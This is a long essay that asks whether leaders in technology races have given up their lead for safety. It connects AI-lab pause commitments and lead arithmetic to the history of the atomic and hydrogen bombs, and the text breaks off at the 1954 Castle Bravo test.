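# Whether Leaders in Technology Races Have Spent Their Margin on Caution

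## What it means to spend a lead on caution

In a technology race, two or more states or companies try to reach the same capability first. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons and to reach the Moon. Aircraft makers and drug companies run smaller races all the time, and a handful of frontier AI companies, which train models at or near the highest existing level of capability, are in one now. When the technology is dangerous, the leader can either slow down and use the time to make it safer or keep up its pace.

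Many plans for safe AI assume that the leader will slow down at the critical time. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, makes a conditional promise to do so in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The promise applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that can do the work of its whole research staff, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The company says it will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is under control. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead". *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan for a careful AI company, likewise assumes a responsible leader one to twelve months ahead, whose managers will accept a slowdown of several months.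 Some strategists make the same argument about countries, saying that a lead held by democracies would provide the time for caution.

These are assumptions about how leaders behave, and older races offer some evidence about them. The roadmap recommends its plan but predicts that something "much less reasonable" will happen in practice.

### Leads, margins and what counts as spending

A lead is the time a laggard (an actor that is behind but could still catch up) would need to reach the leader's present capability. Time is a better measure than missiles or test scores, because a gap in missiles means little until one knows how fast the laggard can build them. The margin is the part of the lead that the leader can give up without losing first place. A prudent leader will not plan to use all of it, because leaders rarely know exactly how large their lead is and may need some of that time later.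 In the roadmap, an imaginary company uses most of its lead for a pause and keeps the rest, because the AI systems that take over the work after the pause will also need time to proceed safely.

Spending the lead means giving up time or performance, while ahead, to reduce a recognised danger. Writers on AI usually call this "burning" the lead, as in *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a list from July 2017. Pressing the advantage means using the lead to get further ahead or to deploy sooner.

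Many delays have nothing to do with safety, such as when money runs out, an engine cracks in testing, or chips arrive late. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* counts a general fall in AI funding as one way of slowing dangerous AI, which is sensible if the question is how soon the danger arrives. But a fall in funding doesn't help us judge whether leaders chose caution, because a company that has run out of money has not decided anything about risk.

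Some caution takes no time. For example, Anthropic's policy says that if a competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, the company will make a significant effort to do so but will "not necessarily delay" anything. Such measures may do more good than a pause, but they aren't evidence of whether a leader will give up its position for safety. Moving people from riskier projects to other work, an example AI Impacts includes, does count as spending part of a lead if it slows the leader's own progress for the sake of safety, even if the leader never announces a pause.

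Timing makes this harder to judge, because several plans for AI tell the leader to move fast now and spend its lead later. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* advises a fictional developer called Magma to scale up its AI aggressively until AI has made AI software research more than about three times faster, and only then to consider options such as a long coordinated pause. *Slowing AI* gives the reason, which is that a lead spent now can't be spent later. *How to think about slowing AI* adds that a careful company that slows down alone and too early makes itself irrelevant and leaves the critical systems to less careful companies.

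*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a mathematical model of how to regulate a technology that nobody can undo, treats restraint today as preserving the regulator's option to halt later if bad news arrives in the meantime. But in the same model, people can learn some of what they need to know only by building the technology, so waiting delays that knowledge as well as the technology's benefits.

Until the critical moment comes, observers cannot distinguish a leader that is saving its lead for that moment from one that will never spend it on caution. This is a good reason to look at races that have already reached their dangerous stage, and to give less weight to statements of intent.

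### Five questions

The same five questions help with any case, whether the leader was a government or a company.

1. Did the actor believe it was ahead? Its belief matters more than its true position, since it could only act on what it believed. A company that slows down while it thinks it is second has not knowingly spent a lead, whatever historians find out later.
2. Had it recognised a specific danger? General unease is cheap and nearly universal. A named way for things to go wrong, which somebody inside the organisation had described before the decision, is much better evidence.
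3. Did it give up time or performance? This can mean months of delay, but also a weaker product or a weapon left unbuilt.
4. Was safety the reason? Motives mix, and a press release is a poor guide to them. Papers from before the decision are better.
5. What happened to its lead? The usual excuse for not slowing down is the fear of being overtaken, so it matters whether leaders who did slow down were in fact overtaken, and whether pressing on kept the others in front.

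### Nine months ahead, with a three-month pause

Suppose a leader is nine months ahead, meaning that its rival, working unaided at its present speed, would need nine months to do what the leader has already done. The leader stops raising capability for three months and works on safety, while the rival carries on. A company might realistically tolerate a delay of that length. *What's the short timeline plan?* describes a hypothetical AI company that will follow any safety plan that delays it by no more than three months.

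If the rival keeps to its old pace during a three-month pause, the leader's nine-month lead shrinks to six months. It stays at six months once the leader resumes its old speed. The leader could pause for another three months and still be ahead, but a third pause of that length would bring the rival level.

Now suppose the rival can copy from published papers, leaks and the leader's product, which doubles its speed. Nine months of work then takes it four and a half, so the leader is four and a half months ahead, and a three-month pause cuts that to six weeks. In general, if the rival has *d* months of unaided work to catch up on, copying multiplies its speed by *v*, and the pause lasts *p* months, the remaining lead is *d*/*v* − *p* months. If copying triples the rival's speed in this example, it catches up just as the pause ends.

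A doubling is plausible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, and disclosed little about how it was made. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the release of o1 itself revealed the most valuable fact, that the approach worked at scale. Competitors could then pursue it knowing it could be done.

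Copying can also let a leader pause with little lasting loss of its lead. Suppose a rival makes no progress of its own and reproduces whatever the leader did nine months earlier. If the leader pauses for three months, the gap shrinks to six, because the rival is still working through the leader's older results. Nine months after the pause began, the rival reaches the period in which the leader produced nothing. It stalls for three months, and the gap returns to nine. The roadmap describes a similar case, in which Chinese progress comes mostly from leaked American models and algorithms, and calls an early slowdown there "basically free". This argument is weakest in assuming that the rival will continue to rely on copying. Arbel and Tokson think o1 moved the contest from computing power, where American companies were stronger, to algorithms, where Chinese companies could innovate for themselves.

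In the last variant, the leader's own AI models would have doubled the speed of its research during the three months of the pause. Without the pause, it would have done six months of work to the rival's three, and its lead would have grown from nine months to twelve. With the pause, its lead falls to six. The leader sees itself lose three months, but its lead is six months shorter than it would have been without the pause.

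Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, gives a simple model of how such a gap can widen. Each project produces innovations at its own rate and either publishes them for everyone to use or keeps them. The project that has kept the most innovations to itself leads. If it innovates even slightly faster than the runner-up, the gap grows, even though the rest of the world combined innovates faster than either project. If each innovation also speeds up the next, the gap grows faster still. Leaks, spies and sales work against this, and in Kokotajlo's scenario they cut a one-year lead to six months.

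But the same tools make a pause more valuable. If a leader's models double the speed of safety research too, a three-month pause yields six months of safety work. This is the roadmap's main reason for pausing late. Both the loss from a pause and its benefit grow as the tools improve, and the arithmetic can't show which grows faster.

### The limits of case evidence

History can help with some of this, but one problem with the evidence is that actors in a race often don't know how far ahead they are. Leads in AI are especially hard to measure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way one counts planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Leads also tend to be short. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of a chapter by the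 philosopher Nick Bostrom, puts the historical gap between leading projects and those behind them at a few months to a few years. With gaps that small, a six-month error in estimating a lead can be as large as the lead itself.

Disasters also leave better records than caution does. A plane crash leads to an inquiry, sworn testimony and a published report, while an engineer who persuades a manager to wait two months leaves at most a memo. A count of famous cases will therefore tend to make leaders look more reckless than they were. The opposite bias can occur where a reputation for caution is worth money, because companies then have a reason to describe ordinary delays as responsible ones.

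The cases are few, and the people who pick them usually have a point to make. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Writers can get the same facts right and still draw quite different lessons from them. Soviet spies got inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. The philosopher Toby Ord, in one of the reviewed works, concludes that secrets leak even under tight security, so rivals would stay close behind and leave very little time for last-minute safety work. Kokotajlo notes that, despite the same spies, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build its own bomb.

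Hatz argues that such comparisons can be useful even where the technologies differ a lot, for instance by showing which approaches failed and why. That seems fair, although a handful of cases can't establish how likely the next leader is to slow down. They can refute the claim that leaders always slow down, or that they never do, and can suggest what made the difference. Formal models of races, such as the one in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), *Safety Not Guaranteed*, don't depend on having many cases, but they require assumptions about how the competitors think.

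### Races without a finish line

Some writers reject the word "race" altogether. The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that military AI is an accumulation of dangerous capabilities with no end point, and that a leader who speeds up often makes its competitors speed up too. They accept that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades, but those leads depended on factories, capital and know-how that is hard to write down. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of electricity, which made Edison rich but which every developed country now has.

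Others doubt that the United States and China are racing each other. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a claim that the US–China race is largely a fiction of Western making and that the real race is between companies based mostly in the United States. Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) also judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", AI far more capable than any human.

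If these critics are right, leaders lose less by slowing down than they say. Coming second in electricity did a country little harm, and a leader who expects a similar outcome in AI has a weak excuse for pressing on. There can still be a lead, since that requires only a rival who would take time to catch up. Leaders will also still feel pressure to hurry, because they act on the race they believe they are in. The White House, for example, called its AI plan "Winning the Race".

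The objection is weakest if there is a threshold beyond which the first to arrive can't be caught. For AI the usual candidate is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models. Arbel and Tokson expect that even then, diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity would let competitors catch up. Rendall and colleagues are more worried, and think its early stages are arguably already visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI companies. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, such a threshold is probably not near, but a world that has one is also the world where a leader most needs to make its AI safe before crossing it. The essay's example of a real threshold is the atomic bomb, since a country without it had only ordinary bombs, whereas a country without stealth bombers just had slightly worse planes.

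## The atomic bomb and the American monopoly, 1942 to 1949

The Manhattan Project began as an attempt to catch up with Germany. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, and the Americans assumed that Germany was ahead in turning it into a weapon. The historian Mark Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, finds it hard to imagine the US government investing so heavily in such a futuristic weapon without credible reports of a German project. General Leslie Groves took over the American effort in September 1942. *"Always" the target?* (Makhijani, 1995) recounts that Groves could claim scarce materials at the highest wartime priority, and at times used that rating more than all other programmes combined.

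In late 1944 the Americans learned that they were well ahead of the Germans. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, describes how a unit called Alsos followed the Allied armies across Europe looking for German physicists and their papers. It entered Strasbourg on 25 November and found several physicists in a hospital, disguised as medical staff. They revealed little, but their letters were full of talk about their work. As late as August 1944 the Germans had only just begun work on a reactor, and they had not separated any useful quantity of uranium-235, the type of uranium a bomb needs.

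Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist in charge of the unit's scientific work, judged that the Germans were about where the Americans had been in 1940, or roughly four years behind. Vannevar Bush, President Roosevelt's science adviser, was so sure of the American lead that he told Eisenhower's chief of staff that Eisenhower could take another couple of years to win the war if he needed them. Groves was more guarded in writing, but he too reported that the Germans were behind.

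### Why the work went on

If anything, the project's pace increased after the news from Strasbourg. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, told a security hearing in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder to speed up the work than in the months after Germany surrendered.

The people in charge had stopped thinking of the bomb mainly as an answer to Germany. Makhijani found that a committee of senior officials discussed the first target in May 1943 and favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, a harbour in the Pacific, partly because the Germans would learn more from a dud than the Japanese would. Most of the scientists knew nothing of this, and Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, was amazed when Makhijani told him in 1995. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, describes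 a gradual shift from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon.

The money spent on the project also added pressure to succeed. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt that a failed project would face "relentless investigation and criticism". A War Department official had put it more bluntly: if the bomb worked, Congress wouldn't investigate the project, and if it didn't, Congress wouldn't investigate anything else.

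One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, did leave. He was a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, and he had joined the work only because he feared a German bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This rests on his memory alone, four decades later, and he admits he may not have the exact words. Once it was clear that Germany had no bomb, he asked to go home. Security officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with atomic secrets. He showed that the agents had invented conversations, but they still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944. Holdren's obituary of him, *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds after the German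 threat had gone.

Rotblat later asked others why they had stayed. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some wanted to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and a few feared that leaving would hurt their careers. By his account, most of the scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

The argument about Japan deserves more weight than the rest. The United States was still at war, and officials who expected the bomb to shorten it had a serious reason to finish the bomb without waiting. But the lead over Germany stopped mattering to them, and there is little sign that anyone in authority saw the collapse of the German project as a chance to reconsider.

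### Whether the test would set fire to the air

The project did examine one way the first explosion might cause a catastrophe. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a bomb would heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei, and that the energy released would fuse more nitrogen until the whole atmosphere had burned. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago part of the project, took the idea seriously. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as calling it "the ultimate catastrophe" and saying that Nazi slavery would be better than running the risk.

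Bethe dismissed early on the danger that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but Teller had Emil Konopinski, a skilled calculator, work through the problem at Los Alamos. In a 1991 interview, quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, Bethe said that this work settled the question. The best-known summary of the calculations is LA-602, a report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller dated 1946, the year after the first test.

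The fire can spread only if each region of burning air produces energy faster than it loses it. The air gains energy by fusing nitrogen and loses it mainly as radiation from fast-moving electrons, which escapes because air is transparent to it. Where the physicists did not know a quantity, they chose the most dangerous value they could defend. They assumed, for instance, that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they came close enough to touch. Even with these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

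"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" found that the safety margin shrank as the air got hotter, and treated this as disquieting. But to reach the worst temperatures, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than fifty metres in radius, far more than any weapon then under consideration could heat. The paper concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a spreading fire, but still called for further work because the argument was complicated and the experimental evidence thin.

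Neither Bethe nor Inside Science mentions any delay to the test. The check needed only a few theorists with time to calculate, and the factories carried on as before. The check shows that the project would investigate a specific danger when doing so required few resources. Compton's remark suggests that he, at least, would have given up the race if the result had been bad, but Groves never had to decide whether to do the same.

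### The Chicago scientists and the arms race

The other danger the scientists described before Hiroshima was political. In June 1945 seven members of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, wrote to the War Department about what would follow the first use of the bomb. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011), dissent came from Chicago because the laboratory had done its main job, proving that a chain reaction and plutonium production were possible, and its staff had time for second thoughts.

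*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) advised that, if international control of atomic weapons was achievable, the United States should demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, and offer to renounce it. A surprise attack on a Japanese city would destroy the trust needed for an agreement on international control. The government could still use the bomb on Japan after the demonstration if the United Nations and the American public approved.

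If international control was not achievable, the Franck Report advised against even a demonstration, because the first explosion would show every other country that the bomb worked and start the race. The report estimated that rivals would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level if the Americans kept working hard. Delay would let the United States build a large stockpile before the race began. This restraint was meant to lengthen the American lead, so it was a form of pressing the advantage. The report also warned that enough information might leak to start the race anyway, and that secret development would make other countries more suspicious.

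The report had no effect, and project officials inked out some of its sentences. The four scientists advising the government on the bomb's use, including Oppenheimer and Compton, answered on 16 June that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Byrnes, by then President Truman's representative on the advisory committee, wanted the bomb used quickly and without warning.

The physicist Leo Szilard, one of the seven, tried again with a petition. His first draft asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the current phase of the war, and the next day Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser for advice on how to combat Szilard, according to *On July 4, 1945*, a post on an anti-war blog. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), had 69 co-signers and asked for less. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen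 detailed surrender terms and refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities himself (both requests are reprinted in *The Atomic Bomb*, a guide for history teachers). Neither Truman nor his Secretary of War saw the petition before Hiroshima, according to the museum's introduction to the *Szilard Petition*.

Neither document called for a halt to bomb building, and Franck's group wanted ample support for further development. Even the project's best-known internal critics, then, wanted to use the American lead to bargain for international control rather than to pause.

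### How long the monopoly would last

After August 1945, American officials knew that the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but they disagreed widely about how long the monopoly would last.

Groves told Congress that the Soviet Union would need fifteen to twenty years to build a bomb, more likely twenty. Truman doubted that it would ever build one. The chemist Irving Langmuir told a Senate committee in November 1945 that it would take three years, close to the estimate from Franck's group. Some 300 scientists at Los Alamos signed a memorandum warning against using American progress as a guide to how long another country would take. The Americans had spent years finding out whether a bomb was possible at all, and Hiroshima showed everyone that it was. Arbel and Tokson make the same argument about the release of OpenAI's o1.

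Houghton shows that Groves based his figure more on the difficulty of building factories than on physics. In May 1945 he asked a manager at DuPont, which had built an ammonia plant in Moscow, how long the Soviets would need to copy the American plutonium works. The manager replied that they would not "live long enough to build one of these things". In June the president of DuPont estimated that such a plant alone would take them four or five years, even with the basic plans. In 1948 Groves told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within ten years even if he had sent them the complete blueprints.

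He also tried to lengthen the lead. Under a wartime agreement with Britain, he set out to buy up the world's known uranium, and he pressed for a ban on exports of useful equipment. He believed the Soviets had no high-grade ore, which was largely true. But they had plenty of low-grade ore, which took longer to refine but was good enough. Franck's group had already warned that a country covering a fifth of the world's land was unlikely to lack uranium.

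By the late 1940s the intelligence services had settled on 1953 as the earliest probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb. Houghton calls much of the analysis wild speculation, based on American and German experience and hardly at all on information from the Soviet Union. A joke of the period about smuggling a bomb into an American city in a suitcase portrayed the Soviets as too backward to have invented the suitcase. The scientists who gave shorter estimates had also campaigned for international control, and so lost influence with officials who wanted to keep the monopoly.

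A leader that believes it is many years ahead should have time to be cautious. Hanson Baldwin, the military editor of the *New York Times*, reported in 1947 that officials felt less hurried, and he wondered whether the extra time would bring more reasoned decisions or complacency. In intelligence, at least, it brought complacency. The government had broken up the organisation that had tracked the German atomic project and was slow to replace it.

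### The offer at the United Nations

The strongest evidence that the United States was willing to give up its lead is the plan it put to the United Nations in 1946. The plan began with a report that March by a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and a panel of consultants under David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Many of the ideas were Oppenheimer's. The committee and the consultants doubted that inspectors could police national atomic programmes, so they proposed an international authority that would own or manage the uranium mines and all the dangerous plants. Countries would keep only the safer activities, such as research and medical uses. If a government seized a plant, the others would see it and have time to respond.

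Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch changed it. Under his version, announced on 14 June 1946, violators would face certain punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then settle the controls, while keeping the veto.

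During these talks the US Navy and Army set off two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, on 1 and 25 July, to see what they did to warships. Planning had begun well before Baruch's speech, so the tests were hardly meant as an insult, but Truman went ahead with them anyway. In August he signed a law that restricted the sharing of atomic information even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. The UN commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet consent.

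On a generous reading, the United States offered to give up the most powerful weapon in the world while no other country had one. No country had made such an offer before, and the demand for inspection was made in good faith. Even Franck's group, which badly wanted an agreement, had insisted that "no paper agreement can be sufficient". Stalin had already ordered an all-out bomb programme, and he probably would not have accepted any plan that let foreigners into Soviet plants.

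The less generous reading fits the details better. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories first and give up its own programme, while the Americans kept their bombs until the end of the process. Even then, American scientists would have known how to make more. Truman wrote to Baruch that July that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that nobody else could arm. This fear was reasonable, but it meant that the United States would give up its lead only when it no longer needed the lead for protection. It paused nothing in the meantime. Acheson and Lilienthal probably meant their offer sincerely, but Baruch's plan promised American restraint only later, on conditions that the Soviet Union was very likely to refuse.

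### A small stockpile and no preventive war

The Americans built few bombs at first. Declassified US government figures put the stockpile at 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The early numbers were low mostly because reactors were ageing, material was short and skilled staff had left after the war, rather than because of restraint. Truman was shocked when Lilienthal, by then the head of the new Atomic Energy Commission, told him in April 1947 that the country had no bomb ready for use. The stockpile grew quickly once engineers had solved the production problems and tests in 1948 had proved more efficient designs.

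The United States also showed restraint by declining to use its temporary monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from catching up, although some American officers expected that rival to become a mortal danger. Groves argued in January 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control. Truman's government adopted neither idea. In April 1950 its main strategy paper, NSC-68, rejected preventive war outright, partly because many Americans would find it repugnant and partly because atomic attacks alone would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender. It is hard to separate conscience from weakness as motives, because the United States had few bombs for most of the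 period. The restraint led to the loss of the American monopoly but did not slow American work on the bomb.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Spies had supplied much of the design, a kind of help that Groves had thought would make little difference. The estimate from Franck's group had been almost exactly right. The United States still had far more bombs, and in January 1950 Truman ordered work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb.

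## The hydrogen bomb and the missile build-up, 1949 to 1963

The bomb that Truman ordered in January 1950 would get its energy from fusing light atoms, whereas the Hiroshima bomb had split heavy ones. An ordinary atomic bomb would set off the fusion. Physicists called the weapon the Super and expected it to be up to a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, though nobody yet knew how to make one. Truman's order ended four months of secret debate, in which some of the government's most senior scientific advisers argued that the United States was far enough ahead to go without the Super.

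### The case for leaving it alone

The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, advised the Atomic Energy Commission on science. At its meeting on the last weekend of October 1949, the committee supported further work on nuclear weapons. It asked for studies of new plants to make bomb material, more atomic weapons for battlefield use, and work on "boosters", which use a little fusion to make an ordinary atomic bomb more efficient.

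The committee opposed the Super, although it thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Only full-scale tests could show whether a design worked, so there was no harmless stage of research at which the government could pause. If the bomb worked, its power would have no upper limit, because adding deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, would make the explosion bigger. A version that an aircraft could carry would wreck hundreds of square miles. Nobody could confine such a weapon to military targets, and the committee thought that using it would take "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had. The Super also might not be cheaper than atomic bombs for the area destroyed.

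All eight members present opposed an all-out effort, but they disagreed about how firmly to renounce the weapon. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified commitment never to build it. They feared that a few very large explosions might spread dangerous radioactivity around the world. They doubted the Soviets would have the weapon within a decade, and they didn't think an American programme would deter the Soviets from trying. They argued that if the Soviet Union did build a Super and use it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

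That last step depended on the American lead in atomic bombs, which the majority proposed to rely on while staying out of a race for the Super. The Americans had little or no lead in the Super itself. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), a memorandum to Truman, estimated that the Soviets would probably take about as long as the Americans to develop one.

The other two members, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal was more conditional. They wanted the president to renounce the weapon on ethical grounds and invite other countries to make the same pledge. The pledge would need no inspectors, because the United States could probably detect a foreign test from a distance and would still have its atomic stockpile if another country cheated.

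### Truman's seven minutes

The five commissioners split three to two against the Super. David Lilienthal, the chairman, thought it would add nothing to American strength and would deepen what he saw as an unhealthy faith in atomic weapons. Henry Smyth, a physicist, argued that a decision to refrain would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. The minority, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, preferred to approach the Soviets secretly about international control and to build the weapon if that failed.

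Strauss had started the argument with a memorandum in early October calling for an intensive effort on the hydrogen bomb. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) wrote that the country must be as completely armed as any possible enemy, and that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds. He answered the fear of worldwide contamination by writing that the commission had told Truman that perhaps ten of these bombs might pollute the atmosphere dangerously, but later studies had raised the number to many hundreds.

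The most detailed rebuttal came from Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. In a long letter to Truman, he argued that the scientists contradicted themselves by treating the Super as uniquely terrible while claiming that ordinary atomic bombs could do as much in reply. By his figures, 143 atomic bombs would be needed to match one Super that destroyed a thousand square miles. He also noted that American and British intelligence had just missed the date of the first Soviet bomb by three years, so their record was a poor basis for assuming that the next one was a decade away.

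Opponents of the Super did contradict themselves by calling it both monstrous and of little extra use, but this damages their case less than McMahon thought. They argued that only two or three Soviet cities were large enough to need such a bomb, chiefly Moscow and Leningrad, at about 120 and 110 square miles. McMahon replied that the list might soon grow, and that air bases, fleets, troops and clusters of smaller towns were also suitable targets. But he agreed that the Super threatened American cities most, and ships could carry Supers too heavy for any aircraft into American harbours. A country more exposed to the weapon than its enemy could reasonably regard it as both monstrous and of little extra use to itself. McMahon's point about intelligence is harder to answer.

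The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The United States Military Position* (1949) made the briefest case for going ahead, arguing that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon and that American restraint would not stop the Soviets from developing it. Truman had already accepted this view when Lilienthal, Secretary of State Acheson and the Secretary of Defense met him for seven minutes on 31 January 1950. According to Acheson's assistant, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, and when everyone nodded he said there was no choice. He didn't ask how soon they could do it or how much harm would follow if they got there first, although the answers determine whether a leader has any margin to give up.

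McGeorge Bundy, who later became President Kennedy's national security adviser, studied the decision for The New York Review of Books in 1982. He thought Truman chose correctly between the two options he was shown, since neither Oppenheimer nor Conant gave a solid reason to expect the Soviets to follow an American example. But Fermi and Rabi's idea amounted to a third option, a ban on large fusion tests. Each side could have checked the other's compliance from outside its territory, and theoretical work could have continued. No one proposed this to Truman, and there is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to explain it further. The committee had accepted strict secrecy, while the bomb's supporters lobbied hard.

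### What refusal would have risked

The first American superbomb test, called Mike, took place on 1 November 1952 and released the energy of ten million tons of TNT, or ten megatons. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that partly used fusion in August 1953, and its first true superbomb in November 1955. The American lead in true superbombs was about three years.

York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, used these dates to work out what would have happened if Truman had said no. Herbert York had been the first director of Livermore, the country's second weapons laboratory. In his worst plausible case, the Soviets keep to their actual schedule despite American restraint, and the Americans start in earnest only after the Soviet test of August 1953. Truman's programme had taken not quite three years to reach the Mike test, so at the same pace the Americans would have tested an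 equivalent device in April 1956. York thought faster computers and results from the booster work could have brought that forward to September 1955. Either date is within months of the Soviet test of November 1955, and both sides would then have needed several years to turn a prototype into a stockpile. Meanwhile the United States would have had far more atomic bombs, including a half-megaton design that it tested in November 1952.

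York thought it more likely that without the Mike test the Soviets would have taken until 1957 or 1958, because they learned from Mike that a much better design existed. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists goes further and argues that the fallout may have contained evidence of the essential secret, that the fusion fuel had burned under strong compression. Historians disagree about this, and Soviet instruments were probably not good enough to detect that evidence. Even without the debris, news of the test's success was useful to the Soviets, as news of Hiroshima had been.

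Bundy found York's argument persuasive technically but not politically, because he thought no president could have survived an apparent Soviet breakthrough after deciding not to build the hydrogen bomb. York also wrote knowing the Soviet dates. Still, the scientists who gave advice in 1949 had allowed for the Soviets going ahead, and York's worst case suggests they were right to be confident in the atomic stockpile. The United States could probably have given up most of its three-year lead without falling seriously behind.

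The scientists might not have kept to their advice once the weapon looked easy to build. In early 1951 Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a way for a small atomic explosion to ignite any amount of fusion fuel. Oppenheimer told his security hearing in 1954 that people go ahead with something "technically sweet" and argue about its use afterwards. He said he could not imagine the 1949 report having the same tone if its signatories had known about the new design. Some of their restraint, then, had depended on doubting that the Super would work.

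### Bush's proposal to wait

Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's wartime science adviser, tried to stop the first hydrogen bomb test in 1952. He belonged to a disarmament panel that Acheson had appointed and Oppenheimer chaired. According to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), Bush suggested on 6 May that the United States and the Soviet Union might promise each other not to test a hydrogen bomb, as a way to test Soviet good faith without inspecting Soviet territory. He called it an illustration rather than a firm proposal. John Ferguson, a State Department official, objected at once that it would undercut the American position that disarmament had to begin with disclosure and inspection.

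Later that month the panel decided to recommend postponing the test. Its members argued that a successful test would prove to the Soviets that the bomb was possible and make them work harder. They also argued that hydrogen bombs on both sides would hurt the United States and Western Europe more than the Soviet Union, because they had more large cities to lose, and that the United States could safely wait because it had a long lead in atomic bombs. Bush also thought it wrong to hold the test days before a presidential election and leave the winner with a more dangerous world.

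Paul Nitze, who ran policy planning at the State Department, replied that the Soviets would use a ban to catch up and then break it. He also hoped that an American hydrogen bomb would frighten them into an agreement. His objection to a ban was serious, though the American atomic stockpile would have limited what the Soviets could gain by cheating. The evidence does not support his hope for an agreement, because the Soviets answered the American test with hydrogen bombs of their own.

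By this time few people supported postponing the test. Some of the opponents of 1949 had left office and others had changed their minds. The acting Secretary of Defense was asking for a review of the programme under the title *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*. Acheson judged that technical success and political support had made the test unstoppable, and in October he and the Secretary of Defense, Robert Lovett, rejected a postponement. Lovett suggested destroying the papers, and Truman never saw the proposal.

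Truman would have accepted a much shorter delay. He didn't want the Mike test mixed up with the election, and he let it be known that he wouldn't mind if a technical problem delayed it a few days. A member of the Atomic Energy Commission flew to the Pacific to look for such a problem, but the weather was good and the test went ahead on schedule.

### Castle Bravo

Mike was an experimental device the size of a building, which weighed around eighty tons and used liquid deuterium as fuel. On 1 March 1954, in the Bravo test at Bikini Atoll, the Americans detonated a version that an aircraft could carry. Its designers expected a yield of about six megatons, but the actual yield was fifteen.

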